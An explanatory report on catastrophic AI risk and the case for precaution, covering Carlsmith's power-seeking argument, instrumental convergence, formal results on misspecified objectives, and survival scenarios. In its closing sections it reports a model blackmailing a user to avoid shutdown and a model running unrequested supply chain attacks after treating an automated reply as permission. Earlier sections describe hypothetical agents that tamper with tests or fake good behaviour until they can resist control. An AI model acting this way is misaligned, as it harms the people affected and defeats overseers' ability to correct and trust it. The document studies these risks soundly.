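# Catastrophic AI risk without precaution, and the macrostrategic case for steering AI development

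## The claim and the terms it uses

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes very many deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. People who warn of it usually claim that powerful AI could be catastrophic if its makers and users take too little precaution. Many also argue that the order, pace and direction of AI development may shape humanity's prospects for a very long time, and that people should therefore steer it early and build safety in from the start.

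Titus and Russell (2023) state the claim briefly in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI security: "without adequate precaution, the risks could prove catastrophic". The sentence combines a forecast that AI could do catastrophic harm with a counterfactual that precaution would change the outcome. The rest of the paper recommends taking the precaution and steering AI towards the good of society. A reader can accept some of these points and reject others. A fatalist accepts the forecast but denies that anything will help, and someone else may think the precaution would work but still find it too expensive.

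The word "could" in the claim covers any probability above zero. "Adequate" is a bigger problem because, if adequate precaution means whatever would prevent the catastrophe, the claim is close to true by definition and no evidence could count against it. Testing the claim requires naming the precaution first and then asking how much difference it makes, which Titus and Russell do not do. They cite *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the danger. They also write that putting safety goals first in research makes hazards considerably less likely, but they don't estimate by how much. That is forgivable in a survey, but it leaves unproven both the forecast of catastrophe and the claim that precaution would make it less likely.

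### Three quantities

Debates about AI risk often turn on a single percentage, when the decision depends on at least three quantities. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe over some period if nobody adds to existing precautions, p₁ the probability if people adopt some specified further measure, and C the cost of that measure. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, in the same units as C. On the simplest test, the measure is worth taking if

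(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and consider two measures in two different worlds, each costing 5 units.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Expected loss avoided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 20% | 19.9% | 1 | 5 |
| Measure B | 1% | 0.2% | 8 | 5 |

Measure A fails even though the chance of catastrophe is one in five, because it barely changes that chance. Measure B passes even though the chance is twenty times lower. So p₀ alone does not determine whether a measure is justified. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's now-closed Global Priorities Institute, makes the similar point that an accurate account of the danger does not settle whether reducing it should be a priority. That also depends on how tractable the problem is and on what else people could do with the same effort.

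The test is crude. It treats the probabilities as known, and defenders of a precautionary principle would object to that. Such a principle holds that a serious threat can justify action before the science is settled. Also, p₁ is not always lower than p₀. A pause by careful developers would make things worse if it let careless ones take the lead.

The word "further" also matters because the existing level of precaution changes over time. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release of November 2025, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled that year, though how well the frameworks work in practice remained uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that the company's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after a July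 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A forecaster who expects companies to react to warnings in this way will give a lower p₀ than one who assumes they won't, even if the two agree about everything else.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk is the extreme form of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. A worldwide dictatorship that AI made impossible to remove might count as existential even if it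 killed far fewer people.

The distinction affects both the size of L and the burden of proof. Someone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent will put an enormous value on L, so even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction will look very valuable. The Global Priorities Institute notes that concern about the largest AI risks need not depend on counting future generations, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning about people alive now might justify it. An argument that AI could kill several million people must also explain why the harm would spread everywhere and why the survivors could not rebuild before it can conclude that AI could cause extinction.

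### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do deliberate harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Chin maps the weapons case as a chain from a model with the relevant capability, through the release of the weapon, to mass injury and death. That capability is also useful for medical research, so developers cannot remove it without losing some of that benefit. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that political or military leaders already in office could also misuse AI, by replacing human staff with AI systems loyal only to them and so staging a coup without needing many supporters. Their work appears on *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, the home page of Forethought, a small research nonprofit.

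Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. It usually starts from misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The harm can occur without any human wanting it. Loss of control can happen suddenly, if a capable system evades or disables oversight before anyone can respond.

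On the slow route, people gradually lose influence. Companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until people have little say in how their economy or state runs and no easy way to regain it. Each step may look sensible, and this can happen without any system malfunctioning. Chin treats this separately from sudden loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks slightly differently. It lists loss of control under malfunctions and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside disruption of labour markets.

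These routes call for different measures. Identity checks on customers may stop a would-be poisoner, but they do nothing about a system whose own goals are wrong. Neither identity checks nor better-aligned systems would by themselves keep people involved in decisions. Chin also complains, fairly, that most writing on extinction from AI is vague and *a priori*, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to it.

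### What counts as precaution

A precaution is a measure that people take before anyone has proved harm, at some sacrifice, to make the harm less likely or less severe. In the least demanding cases, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, or pays people to attack it and report the flaws (red-teaming). Precautions can also be built into a product. Titus and Russell propose that software for designing proteins or DNA should screen for hazardous sequences while it generates them, as part of an approach they call violet teaming. Research counts too, such as the work the Global Priorities Institute lists on reading models' internals and on designing agents that do not resist shutdown. The more demanding precautions are, in increasing order, limits on who may obtain the computer hardware that advanced AI needs, an agreed slowdown, and a halt in development.

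The precautions in this range differ enormously in their drawbacks. A pre-release test takes staff time and perhaps delays release by some weeks, whereas a halt prevents the next systems from doing any good for as long as it lasts. Titus and Russell, despite their alarm, warn that undue regulation of AI in the life sciences would probably hurt the economy and national security, and they point to AI-designed drug candidates then entering clinical trials. People who are "for precaution" can therefore support very different policies. Two people who accept the conditional claim can disagree completely about a pause, because one thinks it would give us time to understand the danger and the other thinks continued progress with heavy investment in safety would do more good.

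### Macrostrategy and trajectories

Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects, and which choices matter most. The word comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until it closed on 16 April 2024. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the idea guided the institute's work from the start, but the term emerged only in its later years. Much of that work was a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that radically change the value of a course of action, as when a traveller discovers that the map is upside down. Sandberg acknowledges that the work rested on the assumption that researchers could study long-term outcomes with some rigour and learn something useful for decisions.

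Bostrom has since founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Forethought, which Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started in 2024, calls itself an AI macrostrategy research group and works mostly on problems other than misalignment, such as concentrated power and the governance of new weapons. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on AI macrostrategy, and lists the AI Futures Project and ACS Research among the other groups doing it. Several of these groups do not use the word "macrostrategy". 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that researchers can seldom check their conclusions, because they theorise about systems and political situations that do not yet exist.

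Titus and Russell use "macrostrategy" more loosely than Bostrom, to mean directing whole fields of technology towards good futures. Their sense presupposes that someone can do the directing and will know which way to go, while Bostrom's leaves this open. Steering AI means influencing its trajectory, which is to say which capabilities arrive, in what order, how fast, and under whose control. A trajectory can be dangerous at its transitions (step risk) or through time spent in a hazardous condition (state risk), and a change of pace may affect the two differently.

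### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They now do a good deal of skilled technical work but still fail at much of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. On its original chart, that length doubled about every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and harder to measure. Models still lag in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. OpenAI estimates that agents'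 unaided success on its internal research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that benchmarks and forecasts badly overstate what agents manage in messy real work, and that the gap is widening. He has a strong case about what agents can do now, since they still fail at more than half of those two-to-four-hour tasks. The pace of improvement is harder to judge. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a METR study at the developer Anthropic. The study estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with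 an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the speedup to AI's own contribution. Anthropic redacted the study's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that bears most on whether the speedup will last.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability figures are relevant to the forecast because a system that cannot do difficult tasks is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that requires them. They provide little evidence about whether a capable system would do harm, or whether a given precaution would prevent it.

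Theory can show that a route to catastrophe is coherent and which premises a sceptic has to deny, but not, by itself, how often those premises hold. Sandberg recounts work with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand on the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet. They argued that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance of a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic can be larger than that probability. The same reasoning undercuts arguments that AI is almost certainly safe or almost certain to cause catastrophe.

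Laboratory experiments are the best source of evidence about the counterfactual, because researchers can run the same model with and without a safeguard and measure p₀ − p₁ for a small, staged harm. That difference may not carry over to stronger models and real stakes, and most disputes about such experiments are about whether it does.

Incidents show what happens outside the laboratory under the precautions people actually had in place. They are hard to turn into rates, because nobody publishes reports on the runs in which nothing went wrong. The historical record also under-represents disasters that leave no observers, because observers can only look back on a history they survived. More data will not fix this bias, which Sandberg and his colleagues call the anthropic shadow.

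Surveys and forecasts show what informed people believe and how much they disagree. But unless the question specifies the precautions, a respondent's 10% might be p₀, p₁ or some blend of the two, and agreement among experts who have all read the same arguments is not independent evidence. Mathematical models can show which assumptions most affect the answer, such as how much a year of delay must improve safety to be worthwhile, but they add no new facts. The engineering record of other hazardous industries is probably the best guide to C and to whether precautions survive commercial pressure, although engineers in those industries learned a great deal from accidents they could study and then prevent from recurring.

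## Theoretical arguments for catastrophe and the objections to them

Loss of control is the route to harm with the most developed theory. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His estimates are for events by 2070, a date he chose because many readers could expect to live to see it. The argument covers only misaligned systems that seek power, not misuse or the gradual loss of human influence, so even a complete refutation would not rule out the other two.

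### The power-seeking argument

Carlsmith first estimates a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They would outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering or political strategy; they would make and carry out plans; and they would understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He does not defend this forecast in detail. If such systems are feasible, he thinks it 80% likely that there will be strong incentives to build them, because planning and strategic awareness help with so many tasks. His main doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the work just as well.

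Carlsmith's alignment premise is that it will be much harder to build a strategic planner that never seeks power in unintended ways, on any input it meets in use, than to build one that sometimes would but still looks worth deploying. He gives this a 40% probability, and it does not require that aligned systems be impossible. One consideration in its favour is that developers now search for systems that score well on measured behaviour, without directly choosing the objectives those systems end up with. On the other hand, training hard against visible power-seeking may prevent much of this behaviour, and a system can fake good behaviour only if it aims to be deployed and escapes detection. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's, adds the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, since a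 system without that knowledge could not tell when faking would help it.

Carlsmith then gives a 65% chance that such systems would do serious damage, which he defines as more than a trillion dollars in total, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Early failures would give people warning, and companies have strong reasons to avoid disasters on this scale. But some developers are much less careful than others, and competition would push the rest to follow them.

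He estimates a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. People might prevent this by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on international bans, as they have largely done with human cloning. These responses could fail if capabilities rise too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes, if safe systems cost more than risky ones, or if a strategic system behaves well until resisting human control is worth the risk.

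Finally, Carlsmith thinks there is a 95% chance that unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. People might survive it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction and civilisational collapse as separate outcomes. Carlsmith doubts the optimistic view that very intelligent systems would discover what is right and do it. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not make it try to win.

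### Why different goals could favour the same means

According to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI could seek power without anyone programming it to, because many of the same means are useful for very different goals. An agent that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to prove a theorem can both do more with extra money and computers, and neither can do anything once someone has switched it off. Carlsmith's list of such means, taken from Bostrom, includes self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, improving one's own abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources.

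As a toy example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off, and its goal ranks the ten at random. In nine cases out of ten, the state it ranks highest requires it to stay on. This fraction grows with the number of states it can reach by staying on.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and harmful, but the system has not tried to gain power. It would be much more dangerous if it also resisted engineers who came to fix it. Training might teach systems never to consider such plans, though Carlsmith suspects this would be delicate in a system that understands how useful gaining power would be. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which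 AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders learned to seize ramps and lock them away, though they were rewarded only for staying out of sight. But nobody was trying to discourage this behavior, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems that developers train not to seize resources.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He assumes that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices rationality alone would favour. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, preserve present desires and keep more choices open for later, but no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concludes that the result supports predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. The ten-state example is consistent with this, since it explains why an agent might keep its options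 open but not why it would take over a government.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI risk, accept that Gallow's result weakens some traditional arguments. They answer that the result assumes total ignorance about an agent's goals, and that the agent's circumstances also matter. If people keep replacing AI systems and frustrating their goals, self-preservation becomes more useful to those systems. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend largely on hostile treatment instead of on rationality alone, and people can choose how they treat AI systems.

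Another critic, Rory Svarc, points out that conflict need not end in destruction, since states with conflicting goals usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues respond that states deter each other because their powers are roughly comparable, and that humans might have nothing with which to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) similarly finds some truth in instrumental convergence but limited predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. So the argument is weakest for the systems people are likely to encounter first. Experiments on trained models are needed to determine which goals training produces, because no theorem about random goals can settle that question.

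### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith multiplies his six probabilities to get the chance that all the premises hold.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment is much harder than misalignment | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
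| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Low-end and high-end values for the premises give a range from about 1% to about 40%. If a reader thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the premises about feasibility and incentives, dropping both from the product leaves 9.9%.

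Carlsmith's 5% estimate already assumes that regulation, testing and reactions to early accidents will prevent many failures, so it is not quite p₀, the probability of catastrophe if nobody adds to existing precautions. Precaution mainly affects the premises about alignment, high-impact failures and disempowerment. The outer columns of the table below give invented values for these three premises in a world that responds badly and in one that takes extra care. The other three premises are unchanged.

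| Premise | Weak response | Carlsmith | Extra precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is much harder | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| High-impact failures | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Product of all six premises | 11.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |

Moderate changes to three premises cut the total by a factor of six. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, so a government cannot use this arithmetic alone to decide whether to fund alignment research or plans to contain a rogue system. It would also need to know which probability is cheapest to reduce.

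Carlsmith discusses a criticism that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower total probability. Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the premises are correlated, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. But people who say they are making this assumption may fail to, because they find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true.

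Suppose alignment is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one. If it is hard, the premises about alignment, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 45% chance overall. Multiplying the three 45% chances together gives 9%, but the chance that all three premises are true is 26%. The correct conditional probabilities are 45%, 72% and 79%, because each premise that turns out to be true is further evidence that the problem is hard.

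Carlsmith's figures for the same premises are 40%, 65% and 40%. He makes the last figure lower because disempowering everyone is a far bigger event than causing a trillion dollars of damage. That may justify the drop, but the correlation is a reason for a higher figure, and he could easily have underestimated it. As a check, he tries a version with three premises, which also gives about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of six. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to happen.

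His total is also a lower bound, because catastrophe could occur even if some premises are false. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes one such path. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned then. The obvious path to extinction has probability p₁p₂p₃. But goals that start out aligned could drift later, and if p₄ is the chance that people cannot correct the system, this adds p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. With p₃ at 40% and p₄ at 25%, the chance of extinction after a takeover rises from 40% to 55%.

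### A theorem about fixed objectives

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect alignment to be hard but does not prove it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about one source of the difficulty, which is that human preferences are too complex to write down. In the paper's model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, r*, and gives an agent an approximation, r̂. The agent learns how its environment works and then picks the policy that scores best on r̂. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the agent produced them.

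Their example is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. It scores well if there are few outages and its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designer could patch this flaw after noticing it, but there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance.

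They define catastrophe using two reference values. V₀ is the best average result, judged by the designer's true preferences, from a policy that uses no information about the world or those preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best average result from an agent that knows the world thoroughly but pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. In the cases they have in mind, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher, because a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

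To stay above that threshold, r̂ must contain a minimum amount of information about r*, measured in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these chances. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results that V̄ averages. D grows as V̄ and σ̄ approach zero. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

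If V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must then supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer would need millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying even one outcome could take terabytes. The theorem holds either way, but whether it is alarming depends on quantities nobody has measured.

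The assumptions are also strong. The main proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since anyone who learns that the designer dislikes one blackout can guess that the designer would dislike another. A second theorem allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes into classes of equal value. The paper argues that the minimum number of bits required stays large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But if the agent could reach some broad class of outcomes in almost any environment, p would be close to one and the minimum would fall to a few bits. Both proofs also assume that what people value is independent of what the world makes achievable.

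Limiting capability changes the result. In a third theorem, the agent still pursues r̂ but is penalised for moving away from a harmless baseline policy. Under a mild condition, for any information budget above zero, there is some approximation r̂ and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than V₀. This result is called Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't provide a way to find that level or show that every approximation has one. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. The theorem supports the conditional claim that precaution matters, but the same limits also reduce the good a system can do.

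The theorems concern an agent that keeps optimising a fixed objective, so the abstract's application of these results to any objective from modern industrial AI development is easy to read too broadly. Many AI products have frozen parameters after training and do not explicitly optimise anything in use. The paper leaves open whether such products might behave as if they did, and what happens when a system keeps updating its objective from human feedback.

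### What would have to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, classify the ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. If powerful systems arrive anyway, humanity might survive through alignment, because the systems' goals keep them from destroying it, or through oversight, because people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues compare these four possibilities to slices of Swiss cheese, where the threat destroys humanity only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

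The chance of destruction is the product of the chances that each slice fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four slices has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6%. To get it below 1% with equally reliable slices, each must have about a 68% chance of working even if the earlier ones failed. That is demanding, because whatever defeats one slice may also weaken the next. For instance, very rapid progress would leave less time both to agree on a ban and to solve alignment.

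The structure is the same as Carlsmith's, since denying any of his premises is also a way to survive, but the burden of proof changes. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. This is useful for someone who has never asked why things should go well. But the assumption is not evidence, and a person who can't think of a convincing way out may have missed one.

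The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a related objection, that the list may leave out ways to survive and so gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues concede this in principle and accept his suggestion of a fifth story, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones, but they doubt that the omissions make much difference. Even with perfect inputs, this upper bound and Carlsmith's lower bound would not give a range for a single risk, because the two estimates measure different things. Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and counts permanent disempowerment. The survival analysis covers a few thousand years and excludes cases in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free to run their own lives.

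The long horizon makes it much harder to argue that humanity will survive. An oversight system with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. A ban must last just as long, although any country could gain by breaking it. Someone who cares mostly about the next fifty years can accept everything Cappelen and colleagues say about these problems and still be fairly optimistic.

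One working slice is enough only if it covers every route to harm. Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts possible extinctions by who intends them: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system, or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five, and an AI that faithfully obeys its user doesn't protect against a user who wants people dead.

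In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most developed case for a limit on technical progress, or at least against a runaway increase. He argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. For example, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip came to need about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Speeding up one part of a process also helps less once another part, such as running experiments, becomes the bottleneck.

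METR's estimate that AI progress has roughly doubled in pace is some evidence that automation can more than offset these obstacles for a while, but an intelligence explosion would require far more than a doubling. The argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on such an explosion. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, could be dangerous without any superintelligence. Carlsmith also places little weight on self-improvement. If Thorstad is right, people will have more time to correct mistakes, which should lower the probabilities of high-impact failures and disempowerment, though not to zero.

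### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which humanity survives without anything dramatic stopping AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society. A new method has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to slowly change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. Naam's evidence that AI agents manage much less in messy real work than on benchmarks is consistent with this account.

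Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system with no access to anything important can do little harm, and they expect organisations to demand a record of reliability on minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones. They argue that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, would have failed at something much smaller first. They would therefore rely on familiar controls such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what each system may access. They favour making society resilient to failures over restricting who may build powerful AI.

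I find their history of slow diffusion convincing, but it protects people only if the danger has to spread through the wider economy.

AI companies adopt their own systems faster than anyone else, and a serious failure could begin inside one of these companies. A good record on minor tasks is also less reassuring if Carlsmith is right that a strategic system might behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so.

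Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend many of the same controls, including giving each system only the permissions it needs. But they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen those controls. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction might then cause a loss of control, even if researchers had solved alignment.

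Both sides therefore want precautions, since audits and restricted permissions are precautions. They disagree about whether organisations will adopt and keep them without much extra pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary commercial and legal incentives will do much to make organisations take these precautions, which implies a low p₀.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Slow diffusion is less reassuring if harm can also build up slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

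She explains the mechanism with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small error spreads from one system to others that depend on it, and feedback makes it larger. Near a critical threshold, another modest shock can change the behaviour of the whole network. In her illustration, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

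The scenario makes accumulative risk easier to understand, but it does not show that the risk is large. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie. Societies also repair damage, so reaching a threshold would require damage to outpace repair for years. Unless there is some reason the survivors could not rebuild, her argument supports a risk of catastrophe better than a risk of existential catastrophe.

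Accumulative risk also makes it harder to know when to act. Vredenburgh worries that no single year of AI development would add enough danger to trigger a precautionary rule. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a decision-maker should also count how each year's development makes later development more likely and harder to reverse. They argue that the total risk would at some point cross the rule's limit, but admit that this point would be hard to recognise in practice.

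### Credences and frequencies

Carlsmith's 5% is a credence, or degree of belief, rather than a frequency, since there is no record of how many civilisations that built such systems lost control of them. He reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

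Theory can show that catastrophe is possible and how far an estimate should move if one premise changes, but not how likely the premises are to hold. For example, the theorem by Marklund and colleagues proves that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't give the probability that a real system will satisfy them. Stix and colleagues understandably decline to give any probability for loss of control. Carlsmith prefers to give rough numbers because people's actions are often bets about the future anyway, and stating the odds makes it easier for others to dispute the estimates.

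## Laboratory experiments on AI behaviour with and without safeguards

Experiments can partly test whether trained systems use harmful means that nobody requested. But few published experiments compare the same model with and without a safeguard while keeping everything else the same. Many compare an older model with a newer one, so capability and training change together. Others test a model only with its safeguards off. Such results are some evidence about p₀, the risk without further precaution, but they don't show how much a given precaution would lower it.

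### The blackmail test and the need for controls

In the 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic let AI models read the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut them down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, all the models tried to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled it.

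Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that the researchers elicited blackmail by closing off the harmless options one by one. If a model proposed emailing the chief executive, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch wanted a shocking demonstration that would educate people about the risk. Removing the alternatives is a reasonable way to show that a model can choose blackmail, but the percentage of runs that end in blackmail then depends on how thoroughly the researchers removed them, so it doesn't measure how often models would choose blackmail in ordinary use.

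The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, argued in July 2025 that many such tests rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers eager to talk to apes read too much into chimpanzees' signing. An obvious control for the blackmail scenario is the same emails without the planned shutdown. If a model still blackmailed the user in that version, self-preservation could not be the explanation.

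AISI's own findings were fairly reassuring at the end of that year. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. This was no longer true by the autumn of 2026.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

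In September 2026 AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had run before the model's public release. AISI gave Astra a simulated security exercise with a defined scope and counted how often it went outside that scope and completed a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The test ran without the model's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that normally screen for and block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

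This comparison varies only the model, so it doesn't show the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI built its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, and the rate with the classifiers on might be close to zero. But that rate was not measured, so how far the classifiers would reduce the 29.2% rate seen without them is unknown. AISI did vary one simple precaution, the wording of the instructions. When it rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

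Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model that asks first is easier to control, provided someone is there to refuse. The obvious next experiment is to have a person refuse permission in place of the automated reply.

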